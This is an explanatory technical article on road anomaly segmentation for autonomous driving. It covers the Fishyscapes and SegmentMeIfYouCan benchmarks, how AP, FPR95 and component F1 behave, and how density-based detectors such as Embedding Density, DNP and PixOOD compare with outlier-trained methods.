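# Density scoring, outlier-trained segmenters and mask rejection scores on road anomaly benchmarks

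## The task, the benchmarks and how they score methods

Road anomaly segmentation is a computer vision task in which a program marks every pixel in a car camera's image that belongs to an object outside the fixed list of classes its vision model can name. Typical examples are lost cargo, a cow and a boat trailer. The task grew out of semantic segmentation, in which a neural network gives each pixel one class label. Most work on it starts from networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of European city street scenes with 19 classes, including road, car, person, vegetation and sky. These 19 are the inlier classes, and an anomaly is a pixel or object that belongs to none of them. A car in an odd colour is not an anomaly because it still belongs to the car class.

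Researchers compare methods on two public benchmarks, Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021). Both remain in use. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, reports results on each.

### From image to anomaly score

A segmenter begins with its backbone, the pretrained part of the network, which turns the image into a coarse grid of features. A feature is the vector of activations the network computes for one pixel or patch. With one grid position for every 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels becomes 128 by 64 feature vectors. Later layers bring the grid back to full resolution and compute 19 numbers for each pixel, z₁ to z₁₉, one per inlier class. These are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

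p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the pixel takes the label with the highest probability.

The 19 class probabilities add up to one whatever the camera is pointing at, with no option for "none of the above". Training pushes only for confident, correct labels on inlier pixels. It doesn't control where the features of an unfamiliar object end up, and they can easily fall well inside the region the network assigns to a known class. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which DeepLabv3+, a leading segmenter of the time, labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence.

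An anomaly score adds the missing warning. It is one number per pixel that should be higher for anomalies than for inliers, and a threshold on it yields a mask of suspect pixels next to the ordinary class labels. The simplest scores need no extra training, because they reuse what the network already outputs:

- Maximum softmax: 1 − max_c p_c, high when no class has a large probability.
- Entropy: −Σ_c p_c log p_c, high when the probability spreads over many classes.
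- Maximum logit: −max_c z_c, high when even the best class has a small logit.

These scores can disagree. For example, a pixel on a van might have a logit of 10 for car, 10 for truck and 0 for the other 17 classes, while a pixel on an unknown object has a logit of 3 for one class and −2 for the other 18. The highest softmax probability is 0.50 for the van and 0.89 for the object, so maximum softmax rates the van as much more anomalous. Entropy is similar for both (0.70 for the van and 0.66 for the object). Maximum logit correctly rates the object as more anomalous, because its highest logit is 3 and the van's is 10.

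Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in their survey *From Pixel to Mask*, attribute the weakness of maximum softmax to this competition between similar classes. They add that the usual size of the logits differs from class to class, so under maximum logit, a class with low logits can look anomalous even where the label is right. How much the choice of score matters depends on the test set. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, tried maximum logit and entropy on the same network. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, a set of small road hazards, maximum logit reached an average precision of 60.2% and entropy 36.9%. On RoadObstacle21, also a set of objects on the road, both reached 42.7%.

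### The test sets

Six test sets carry most of the published comparisons.

| Test set | Test images | Where the images come from | Evaluated area | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | Web photographs | Whole street scene | Hidden |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | Recordings in Switzerland and Germany | Road only | Hidden |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | Recordings around Stuttgart | Road only | Public |
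| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Same source recordings | Whole street scene | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Cityscapes images with pasted objects | Whole street scene | Hidden |
| RoadAnomaly | 60 | Web photographs | Road and its surroundings | Public |

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 are the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. For RoadAnomaly21, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, collected 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene with at least one anomaly. The anomalies are of 26 types. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) lists elephants, cows, horses, aeroplanes, tractors, boat trailers, a tent and a piano among them. Animals are the only anomalies in 59 of the 100 images. The objects can be anywhere in the picture, even in the sky, and the largest covers more than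 a third of its image.

In RoadAnomaly21, anything that fits the definition of a Cityscapes class is labelled an inlier, and a region that clearly fits none is labelled an anomaly. Mountains, water, street lights and doubtful regions go into a third category, void. The evaluation ignores void regions, so a false alarm on a street light does not lower a method's score.

RoadObstacle21 has the narrower, more practical aim of finding anything on the road ahead that a car should not drive over. The organisers placed 31 kinds of object, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, on several kinds of road surface and photographed them at different distances. In principle a known object would also count as an obstacle, but they chose only objects that are also anomalies by the Cityscapes list. Everything off the road is void. They also recorded 85 images at night and in extreme weather, but kept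 these out of the main 327 because of the domain shift, a change of camera, place, light or weather that leaves the classes unchanged.

LostAndFound-NoKnown is a cleaned version of LostAndFound, a 2016 dataset recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. The original shows small hazards on the ground in housing areas, industrial areas and car parks. Its hazards included children and bicycles, although Cityscapes has classes for people and bicycles. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children or bicycles from the test split, which left 1,709 labelled objects of seven types. The number of images somewhat overstates the set's variety, because they are video frames and one sequence contributes 18 nearly identical ones.

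Fishyscapes Lost and Found draws on the same source recordings as LostAndFound-NoKnown, so the two are not independent tests. The original labels cover only the objects and, coarsely, the road. For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues also labelled the background, so a false alarm on a house front now lowers the score. They also thinned out repetitive sequences, excluded children and bicycles, and split the rest into 100 public validation images and 275 test images from separate locations.

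Fishyscapes Static is a synthetic dataset made by pasting objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, into the validation images of Cityscapes. The objects belong to 12 classes that Cityscapes lacks: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and TV monitor. Their size and position are random, except that mammals tend towards the lower half of the picture and birds and aeroplanes towards the upper half. Post-processing matches the objects to the look of Cityscapes, and some images get artificial fog. Shoeb and colleagues left the dataset out of their comparison because many methods make their training images in a similar way.

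The older RoadAnomaly, from 2019, has 60 web images of animals, rocks, tyres, rubbish and construction equipment. Shoeb and colleagues skip it as well, saying that its camera heights and viewpoints are unlike those of a normal car. Chan and colleagues turned it into RoadAnomaly21 by dropping poor images, correcting labels and adding 68 new photographs. This implies that about a third of the RoadAnomaly21 images had public labels, in a rougher form, before the new benchmark hid them. Labels for the objects in Fishyscapes Lost and Found have also been public since 2016, through the original dataset.

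Hidden labels are meant to prevent a form of overfitting that Blum and colleagues describe. If a benchmark publishes both its inlier data A and its anomalies B, a high score could come from a method that separates A from everything else or from one that has only learned to separate A from B. SegmentMeIfYouCan publishes the test images but keeps the labels private, and researchers upload their predictions. Fishyscapes is stricter and requires researchers to submit the program itself, which the organisers run on their own machines. Its third part, Fishyscapes Web, was meant to paste freshly downloaded objects into Cityscapes images every three months, so that old submissions would be tested on new objects. That would be close to an ideal test for this kind of overfitting, but Zhao and colleagues found no update after August 2022.

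### Average precision and FPR95

Both benchmarks rank methods mainly by average precision (AP), which many papers write as AuPRC. A method flags every pixel whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve. The calculation pools the pixels of the whole test set, so the same threshold applies to every image and each object counts in proportion to its area. In RoadAnomaly21 the objects range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so the largest counts as much as about 7,000 objects of the smallest size.

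FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels a method wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, so lower is better. It measures performance at a single threshold, and a demanding one, because the threshold depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to find. A method that finds most objects cleanly but misses a few entirely can score well on AP and badly on FPR95. On RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues report an AP of 52.6 for road inpainting, which erases patches of road, repaints them and looks for differences, and 37.2 for image resynthesis, which redraws the whole scene from the predicted labels. But image resynthesis has the better FPR95, at 4.7% compared with 47.1% for road inpainting.

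AP has a property that is easy to forget when reading a row of results: it depends on how common anomalies are in the test set. Write a for the share of pixels that are anomalous, b for the share that are inliers (void takes up the rest), r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = r·a / (r·a + f·b).

Chan and colleagues report that anomalous pixels make up 13.83% of RoadAnomaly21 and 0.23% of the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, while inliers make up 82.17% and 81.13%. Consider a detector that catches 95% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 1% of inlier pixels. In RoadAnomaly21, its correct flags cover 0.95 × 13.83 = 13.14% of all pixels and its false ones 0.01 × 82.17 = 0.82%, so its precision is 13.14 / 13.96, or about 94%. In the Fishyscapes set, its correct flags cover 0.22% of all pixels and its false ones 0.81%, so its precision drops to about 21%,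 even though it is no worse at telling anomalies from inliers. To get back to 94%, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.017%.

The level of pure chance moves in the same way. A random score flags anomalies and inliers at equal rates, so its precision is simply the anomalous share of the evaluated pixels at every threshold. That comes to about 14% for RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% for the Fishyscapes set. Blum and colleagues ran a random score on their hidden test sets and got an AP of 0.3 on Lost and Found and 2.5 on Static. The same sums for the two road-only sets give:

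| Test set | Anomalous pixels | Inlier pixels | Precision at 95% recall and 1% false positives | Chance AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 94% | 14% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 0.23% | 81.13% | 21% | 0.3% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 23% | 0.3% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 0.12% | 15.31% | 43% | 0.8% |

The two bottom rows have the same share of anomalous pixels. They differ only in how much road surrounds the objects, and this difference nearly doubles the precision.

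So AP is safe for comparing methods within one test set, but not for comparing results across test sets, where the higher AP can belong to the worse result. Maximum softmax scores an AP of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 5.6 on the Fishyscapes validation set, but 28.0 is only twice the chance level, while 5.6 is about twenty times it. FPR95, which does not depend on how common anomalies are, improves from 72.0% on RoadAnomaly21 to 40.5% on the Fishyscapes validation set.

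### Counting objects instead of pixels

A driver cares more about whether the system noticed the box on the road than about what fraction of all box pixels it found. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores components, which are connected groups of pixels with the same label. This needs a yes-or-no mask. By default, the benchmark's software makes one with the threshold that gives the best pixel-level result on the test labels, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

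For each true component k, the adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|,

where K̂(k) is the union of all predicted components that touch k, and A(k) is the set of pixels belonging to other true components. Without A(k) this would be ordinary intersection over union, which drops when one predicted blob covers two neighbouring objects. Chan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a blob over two adjacent targets: the ordinary measure is 0.50 and the adjusted one 0.99. For a car the adjusted verdict seems right, since the blocked area matters more than the number of things blocking it.

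Predicted components get a separate measure, the positive predictive value or PPV, which is the share of a predicted component's pixels that lie on true anomalies. Given a cut-off τ, a true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds τ and as missed otherwise, and a predicted component counts as a false alarm if its PPV is at most τ. With TP found, FN missed and FP false alarms,

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP).

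Mean F1 averages this over eleven cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75.

Methods look much worse on these measures than on AP. The best method in the original RoadAnomaly21 results was maximised entropy, which retrains a segmenter to give evenly spread class probabilities on images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its AP was 85.5, but at τ = 0.5 it missed 115 of the 262 true components and raised 421 false alarms in 100 images, for an F1 of 35.4. Mean F1 also depends strongly on post-processing, so a difference between two methods may partly be due to that. By default the software deletes predicted components under 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and under 50 in RoadObstacle21, sizes the organisers chose from the smallest true objects. Without that filter, the mean F1 of maximised entropy on RoadObstacle21 falls from 54.2 to 30.3.

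### What the outlier-data label records

SegmentMeIfYouCan allows any training data and any network, and marks whether each method "requires OoD data". OoD (out-of-distribution) data here means data with labels semantically different from the Cityscapes training classes. Fishyscapes also marks this, as well as whether a method requires retraining the segmenter.

A yes can mean very different things. Maximised entropy gets one because it trains on COCO images, and the void classifier gets one because it learns an extra class from the void regions of Cityscapes itself. Blum and colleagues also mark one variant of their own density method, because it used a small validation set containing anomalies to weight the network's layers, but they don't mark a variant that takes the minimum over the layers. Researchers sometimes classify the same method differently. SynBoost, an extension of image resynthesis,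 has a yes in the table of Chan and colleagues and a no for outlier training in that of Shoeb and colleagues.

A "no" is just as imprecise, since the label doesn't cover the backbone. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) uses a "No OoD Data" column in its comparison and acknowledges that knowledge of anomalies can still enter indirectly, through the pretrained representation. For example, a backbone pretrained on a very large image collection has probably processed many images of cows. The label is best read as a record of whether someone deliberately showed the detector examples of non-inliers, and the test objects may still be familiar to the network when the answer is no.

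Most of the methods now competing on these benchmarks belong to three families. Density methods model the features of the inlier training data, and their density score is high where a feature is far from those data or improbable under the model. Outlier exposure trains a model to give high anomaly scores to negatives, which are examples of things outside the inlier classes. Researchers often cut negatives from another dataset and paste them into street scenes to make mixed-content images. Mask transformers, such as Mask2Former, predict whole regions and a class for each, instead of classifying pixels one by one. Their rejection score is high at pixels that no predicted region of a known class covers.

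Methods with outlier exposure usually lead. In the RoadObstacle21 comparison in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, they hold the top six places, with AP from 92.0 to 95.1, while the best method without outlier exposure, PixOOD, reaches 88.9. Four of those six are also mask transformers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of the architecture. But PixOOD leads on LostAndFound-NoKnown in the same survey, by 85.1 to 83.7. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) also reports a new best result on RoadObstacle21 with a density method that trains on no negatives, though it relies on two large pretrained backbones and a general-purpose segmentation model.

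Outlier-trained methods usually lead these benchmarks, and training on negatives may make a network better at detecting unknown objects. But the leading methods may instead score higher because they use stronger backbones, or because the test objects resemble the ones that researchers pasted into the training images.

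## The case for scoring feature density

Almost anything can end up on a road, so no training set can contain an example of every anomaly. Supporters of density scores conclude that a detector should model what is familiar and flag whatever fits the model poorly. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, argue that a system meant to catch every unforeseen deviation can't learn the distribution of novel objects, so it must rely on a model of the inliers. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), in *PixOOD*, object on principle to using negatives, such as COCO objects, as stand-ins for the unknown. They say this assumes what form anomalies take, which "goes against the definition of the word 'anomaly' itself".

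Density scoring also has practical advantages. Inlier examples are plentiful, and Blum and colleagues extracted about 22 million feature vectors from the Cityscapes training images. They could compare versions of their density model by how well each fitted held-out inlier features, and needed anomalies mainly to choose a layer of the network. A method that makes no assumptions about what anomalies look like is also easier to apply in another field. Vojíř and colleagues ran theirs on photographs of factory products, where the anomalies are scratches and missing parts, so training on pasted animals would help little.

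The methods differ mainly in how they describe the region where inlier features lie. Below, x is the feature vector of a pixel or patch, p(x) is its density under the inlier model, and z_c is still the logit for class c.

### Gaussians, flows and mixtures

The simplest description is one Gaussian per inlier class. The Mahalanobis method, which comes from image classification, computes the mean feature μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Its anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the spread in each direction:

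s(x) = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

Suppose inlier features have two dimensions, with variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. A feature two units from the mean scores 4/4 = 1 if it differs along the first dimension and 4/0.25 = 16 if it differs along the second, where inliers vary less.

A single Gaussian is a poor fit for a class such as car, whose patches include wheels, windscreens and doors. Embedding Density, the method of Blum and colleagues, uses a normalizing flow instead. This is an invertible network g that turns each feature x into a vector η = g(x) of the same length. Training adjusts g until the vectors η from inlier features follow a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to compute. The density of the original feature is then

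log p(x) = log N(η; 0, I) + log |det(dg/dx)|,

where the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space around x. The flow has 32 steps. Each one rescales and shifts part of the vector by amounts computed from the rest, normalises the result and shuffles the dimensions in a fixed order. These operations are easy to invert and have a determinant that is cheap to calculate. The anomaly score is −log p(x).

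Blum and colleagues also fitted separate flows to several layers of the segmenter. Negative log densities from different layers have different scales, so they subtracted each layer's average over the training features and took the minimum across layers. A pixel gets a high score only if it is improbable at every layer. On Fishyscapes Static, this raised AP from 40.9 for a single layer to 62.1. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP rose only from 3.0 to 4.3.

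Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GMMSeg*, build the density into the segmenter itself. An ordinary segmenter estimates p(c | x), the probability of a class given the feature. GMMSeg estimates p(x | c), the density of the feature within each class, as a mixture of Gaussians:

p(x | c) = Σ_m π_cm N(x; μ_cm, Σ_cm).

GMMSeg fits the mixtures by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning features to components and re-estimating the components. Bayes' rule turns the densities into class labels. Unlike softmax probabilities, the densities don't have to add up to one, so a feature can have a low density under all 19 classes. In the comparison by Galesso and colleagues, GMMSeg reaches an AP of 55.6 on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set.

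### Nearest neighbours: DNP and cDNP

Deep Neighbor Proximity (DNP), from Galesso and colleagues, stores a sample of inlier features instead of fitting a distribution to them, and measures how far a new feature is from the closest stored ones.

The features come from an ordinary Cityscapes segmenter, preferably one with a vision transformer as its backbone. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them through self-attention. Each self-attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every patch. The better one patch's query matches another patch's key, the more weight the layer gives the second patch's value when it updates the first. DNP uses the keys from the last layer.

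Storing every training feature would make the search too slow, so Galesso and colleagues keep 100,000. They tried random sampling and greedy coreset selection, which builds up a subset that covers the feature space as evenly as possible. Their own variant runs the greedy selection separately for each class and keeps the classes in their original proportions. The score of a test feature is its mean Euclidean distance to the k nearest stored features r₍₁₎ to r₍ₖ₎:

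s_N(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖x − r₍ᵢ₎‖, with k = 3.

Where inlier features are dense the neighbours are close, so the distance serves as a rough inverse of density.

The combined form, cDNP, adds a score from the segmenter's logits, s_P = −log Σ_c exp(z_c), which is a smooth version of maximum logit. Galesso and colleagues enlarge the map of distances to the size of the image, scale both scores by their extremes on the training set and add them:

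s_C = s_N / max s_N + (s_P − min s_P) / (max s_P − min s_P).

This is simple, but a few odd training pixels can set the balance between the two parts.

cDNP reached an AP of 88.9 on RoadAnomaly21, the highest in Galesso and colleagues' comparison among methods without outlier exposure. It is weaker on small objects, with an AP of 72.7 on RoadObstacle21, which they attribute to the coarse grid of transformer patches. The search also takes a lot of computation. An image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 45 × 80 = 3,600 feature positions, so comparing each with 100,000 stored features takes 360 million distance calculations.

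### PixOOD

PixOOD uses DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, and keeps its weights fixed. It reduces each patch's 1,024-dimensional feature to two numbers per inlier class. One is the class logit from a small network trained on Cityscapes labels. The other is the distance to the nearest of up to 1,000 prototypes, points that summarise the training features of that class.

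Finding good prototypes takes some care. Ordinary k-means minimises squared distances, so isolated features attract prototypes that would be more useful elsewhere. Vojíř and colleagues instead minimise

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ (dᵢₖ/βₖ + log βₖ), with wᵢₖ = exp(−dᵢₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ),

where dᵢₖ is the plain distance from feature i to prototype k. The weights wᵢₖ share each feature among nearby prototypes at first and concentrate on the nearest as τ falls during training. The scale βₖ lets a prototype cover a wide area where features are sparse, and log βₖ stops it from growing without limit. Prototypes that attract too few features restart at a randomly chosen training feature. In a small synthetic example with 50 prototypes, soft k-means left 9 in useful positions and the full procedure 32. For Cityscapes, finding 1,000 prototypes per class took 17 hours on one A100 GPU.

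For each class, the logit and the distance are the coordinates of a point u in a plane. PixOOD fits a Gaussian p(u | I) to the inlier patches and sets a very broad Gaussian p(u | O) around zero to represent everything else. The ratio r(u) = p(u | I) / p(u | O) is high for typical inliers. The final score is one minus the share of inliers whose ratio is no higher than r(u). If only 2% of road patches have a ratio as low as a given patch's, that patch scores 0.98 for the road class. A threshold of 0.95 therefore wrongly flags about 5% of inliers, provided the test images resemble the training images. *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) had introduced this decision step for whole images.

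PixOOD's broad Gaussian is a weak assumption about anomalies and requires no examples of them, whereas likelihood-ratio methods with outlier exposure learn the anomaly density from negative examples. But even a plain density threshold implicitly assumes a distribution for anomalies, because it ranks pixels exactly as a ratio to a uniform density would.

### Which methods leave the segmenter alone

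A method is post-hoc if it can be added to a trained segmenter without retraining it. Density methods are often called post-hoc, but they vary in how much training they need.

| Method | Source of features | Fitted on inlier data | Effect on the segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Segmenter | Means and covariance | None |
| Embedding Density | Segmenter | Normalizing flow | None |
| DNP and cDNP | Segmenter | Stored features and score ranges | None |
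| PixOOD | Frozen DINOv2 | Prototypes, small classifier, calibration | Separate system, or replaces it |
| GMMSeg | Segmenter | Mixtures and the segmenter | Built into it |

Mahalanobis and DNP are post-hoc in the strictest sense because they only compute statistics or store features. Embedding Density trains an extra network but keeps the segmenter's 80.3% mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual measure of segmentation accuracy. PixOOD also produces class labels, so it can replace the segmenter, but a car that keeps its existing segmenter has to run a second large backbone for PixOOD. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) addresses PixOOD's speed problem with an implementation that runs entirely on the GPU.

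Published "training-free" labels are unreliable. A results table in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) applies the label to cDNP, which is fair if the segmenter already exists, but also to PEBAL, which fine-tunes its segmenter on negatives.

### Why Embedding Density failed on new roads

Embedding Density reached an AP of 61.7 on LostAndFound-NoKnown but only 0.8 on RoadObstacle21, where a random score gets about 0.3. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to domain shift. LostAndFound-NoKnown matches Cityscapes in camera, lighting and region, while RoadObstacle21 includes road surfaces that Cityscapes lacks. If density is low for anything unfamiliar, an unfamiliar road surface will look as anomalous as an unfamiliar object.

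Because anomalies also take up less of the evaluated area in RoadObstacle21, FPR95 is a fairer comparison than AP.

| Method | AP, LostAndFound-NoKnown | AP, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, LostAndFound-NoKnown | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Density | 61.7 | 0.8 | 10.4% | 46.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 20.9 | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| MC dropout | 36.2 | 3.7 | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Maximum softmax | 30.1 | 15.7 | 33.2% | 16.6% |
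| Image resynthesis | 57.1 | 37.2 | 8.8% | 4.7% |

By FPR95, maximum softmax and image resynthesis do better on RoadObstacle21, so the set isn't harder for every method. Embedding Density gets more than four times worse. Mahalanobis hardly changes, though it also relies on Cityscapes statistics, so not all density scores degrade this way. MC dropout, which isn't a density score, also gets worse. It runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

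The object counts fit the explanation well. At the most lenient cut-off, Embedding Density found 243 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, while Mahalanobis found 95 and image resynthesis 102. But it also raised 10,972 false alarms, about 34 per image. These must be on the road because everything else is void, so the flow gave high scores to much of the road as well as to many of the obstacles.

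A change of camera can't be the whole explanation, though. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, Embedding Density has an AP of only 8.9 and an FPR95 of 42.2%. These images come from the same recordings as LostAndFound-NoKnown, but this benchmark also scores the background, which Blum and colleagues note looks very different from Cityscapes streets. Domain shift therefore explains the result only if it includes unfamiliar scenery filmed with a familiar camera. Even then, Mahalanobis has an AP of 32.9 and an FPR95 of 8.7% on the same images.

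Fishyscapes Web, where the backgrounds are always Cityscapes images, also provides evidence. Between the March and June 2019 editions, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended the pasted objects into the street, changing brightness, colour and blur. The AP of the multi-layer flow fell from 78.9 to 41.9, and that of a nearest-neighbour score from 50.4 to 36.5. Maximum softmax stayed almost the same (17.7 and 17.8), and a classifier with an extra void class rose from 52.9 to 56.8. The objects were also new, but softmax and the void classifier did no worse on them. Much of the flow's earlier success seems to have come from a visual mismatch between object and street rather than from the object being of an unknown kind.

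Later methods avoided this collapse. Shoeb and colleagues list FlowEneDet, another normalizing flow, with an AP of 73.7 and an FPR95 of 1.0% on RoadObstacle21. It learns to separate pixels the segmenter labels correctly from those it mislabels, so it isn't a pure density model. DOoD, from *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024), scores pixels with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. It has an AP of 64.3 and an FPR95 of 2.6%. cDNP does well on RoadAnomaly21, whose web photographs come from all over the world.

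Some of the weakness remains in PixOOD, which had an AP of 68.9 and an FPR95 of 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21. Vojíř and colleagues report that it flagged mountains, forests and known classes with an unusual appearance, such as a car with its roof open. They argue that these are departures from the training data and that detecting them would be useful in many applications. That is reasonable, but it is a different task from the benchmark's, in which an odd-looking car is still a car. RoadAnomaly21 excludes background mountains from scoring, so the errors on known classes probably lowered PixOOD's scores more.

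Domain shift may not be the only cause here either. The original PixOOD produces a separate score for each of 19 classes and must combine them when the whole image is evaluated. The journal version of *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) added a unified model with a single plane, whose coordinates are the highest logit and the distance to the nearest prototype of any class. On whole images, the unified model's AP averaged 76.8 over RoadAnomaly and Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with 55.2 for the best way of combining the separate class scores. Both used the same features and test images, so this part of the loss came from the decision step.

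### The likelihood objection

A more basic objection, which would apply even without domain shift, is that having low density is not the same as being an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues note that a generative model can assign high likelihood to outliers and low likelihood to rare but genuine inliers.

The first problem, well known from image classification, is that a density model can rate anomalies as more likely than inliers. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on. High-dimensional geometry shows how something like this can happen. Suppose the features have 1,024 independent Gaussian dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An inlier's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,024 terms that average 1, so it is almost always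 close to 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. The density is highest at the centre, where there are practically no inliers, and the log density there is about 1,024/2 = 512 higher than at a typical inlier. An anomaly that activated the network only weakly could land near the centre and get a higher density than any real inlier. Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem, because the centre is about 32 units from each inlier, while two inliers are typically about 45 units apart.

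Real features form clusters and are far from this idealised case, so how often the problem occurs is an empirical question. Supporters of density scores reply that it is much better to measure density on features than on pixels. Blum and colleagues argue that a generative model of pixels would have to capture the full complexity of a street scene, while features follow a simpler distribution. They add that whether a pixel is unusual depends on its surroundings, which the feature already summarises. Training for segmentation also encourages similar features for a red car and a blue car, which training a model of raw colours doesn't do.

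The results partly support this reply. Galesso and colleagues plotted the distances and found that they separated inliers from anomalies better than the logits did. DNP also reaches an AP of up to 85.8 on RoadAnomaly, which would be impossible if the features of anomalies usually lay among those of inliers. But Blum and colleagues show a failure in which an anomaly's features lay close to inlier features and got similar likelihoods. They couldn't tell whether the segmenter had mapped both to the same place or the flow was too inflexible to separate them. In the first case no density method can help, because the features no longer contain the difference.

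Semantic features help less with rare inliers such as trains in Cityscapes, because a nearest-neighbour score will tend to be higher where stored examples are sparse. Several design choices deal with this indirectly. Embedding Density takes the minimum score over layers, so a pixel that looks familiar at any one layer gets a low anomaly score. PixOOD calibrates classes separately, which allows the same error rate for each, so the false-alarm rate is no higher for trains than for roads, at least on the training data. The unified model lacks that guarantee, and can keep its overall error at 5% while its errors are concentrated in rare classes. This would barely affect AP because rare classes have few pixels.

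### Layer, backbone and number of neighbours

If feature quality determines whether density scoring works, changing the backbone should change the results a lot. Galesso and colleagues tested four backbones on RoadAnomaly, each pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for segmentation on Cityscapes.

| Backbone | Type | AP, logits only | AP, DNP | AP, cDNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 28.6 | 27.8 | 33.6 |
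| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 40.0 | 40.9 | 46.7 |
| MiT-B2 | Transformer with convolutions | 69.6 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 56.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

Nearest-neighbour distance is slightly worse than the logits with ResNet50 but 23 points better with ViT-S, where adding the logits barely helps. Better segmentation doesn't explain the difference, since ViT-S has a lower mIoU on Cityscapes (72%) than ConvNeXt-T (81%). Researchers who tried nearest neighbours on a convolutional network, as Blum and colleagues did in 2019, had good reason to think the idea was weak.

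Galesso and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to attention heads, which split a transformer's feature vector into groups of dimensions that the network computes separately. ViT-S had an AP of 45 with one head and 80 with its usual six. Its segmentation accuracy also rose, from 63% to 71%, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect on distances. Splitting the features of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, into three groups gives cleaner evidence, because AP rose from 31 to 44 while segmentation accuracy fell by one point.

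The choice of layer matters almost as much. In both convolutional networks, the third of four stages worked best. For ConvNeXt-T, AP was 17.0, 17.2, 32.5 and 27.9 from the first stage to the last. In the last layer of the larger ViT-B, keys reached an AP of 85.4, queries 78.1, values 77.7 and the layer's final output 71.6. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of score. In the 24-layer DINOv2, layers 16 and 21 outperformed layers 1, 6, 12 and 24. Early layers carry too little information about what an object is, and the last layer may have discarded details that training didn't require.

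The best layer also depends on the density model. In DeepLabv3+, the decoder layer that worked best for nearest neighbours gave the worst results of the layers on which Blum and colleagues could train their flow. They chose between layers using the Fishyscapes validation set, which contains anomalies. So a method trained only on inliers can still perform better because its developers used anomalies to tune it.

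Cityscapes training helped DNP as well. With a ViT-B backbone, features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learns without labels, gave an AP of 67.8. The same type of backbone trained for segmentation gave 85.8. DINO still beat both convolutional networks, although it had never trained on Cityscapes labels.

The number of neighbours has a smaller effect. For DNP, three neighbours (k = 3) is close to the best value, and larger values reduce AP. In Blum and colleagues' search, AP rose from 42.3 with one neighbour to 52.7 with 50. Their reference set came from 1,000 images with more than 10,000 features each, which made it at least a hundred times larger than DNP's. With that many features, a feature's 50 nearest neighbours could all still be very close to it. The number of stored features matters more than the number of neighbours. DNP was still improving at one million stored features,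 and with enough features, random sampling did nearly as well as the greedy methods.

The number of prototypes plays a similar role in PixOOD. Vojíř and colleagues measured each change by mean AP over three road datasets, counting only pixels in the road area.

| PixOOD variant | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax of its classifier alone | 73.9 |
| Distance to nearest prototype alone | 81.1 |
| Full method, one mean per class | 88.1 |
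| Full method, 200 prototypes per class | 94.1 |
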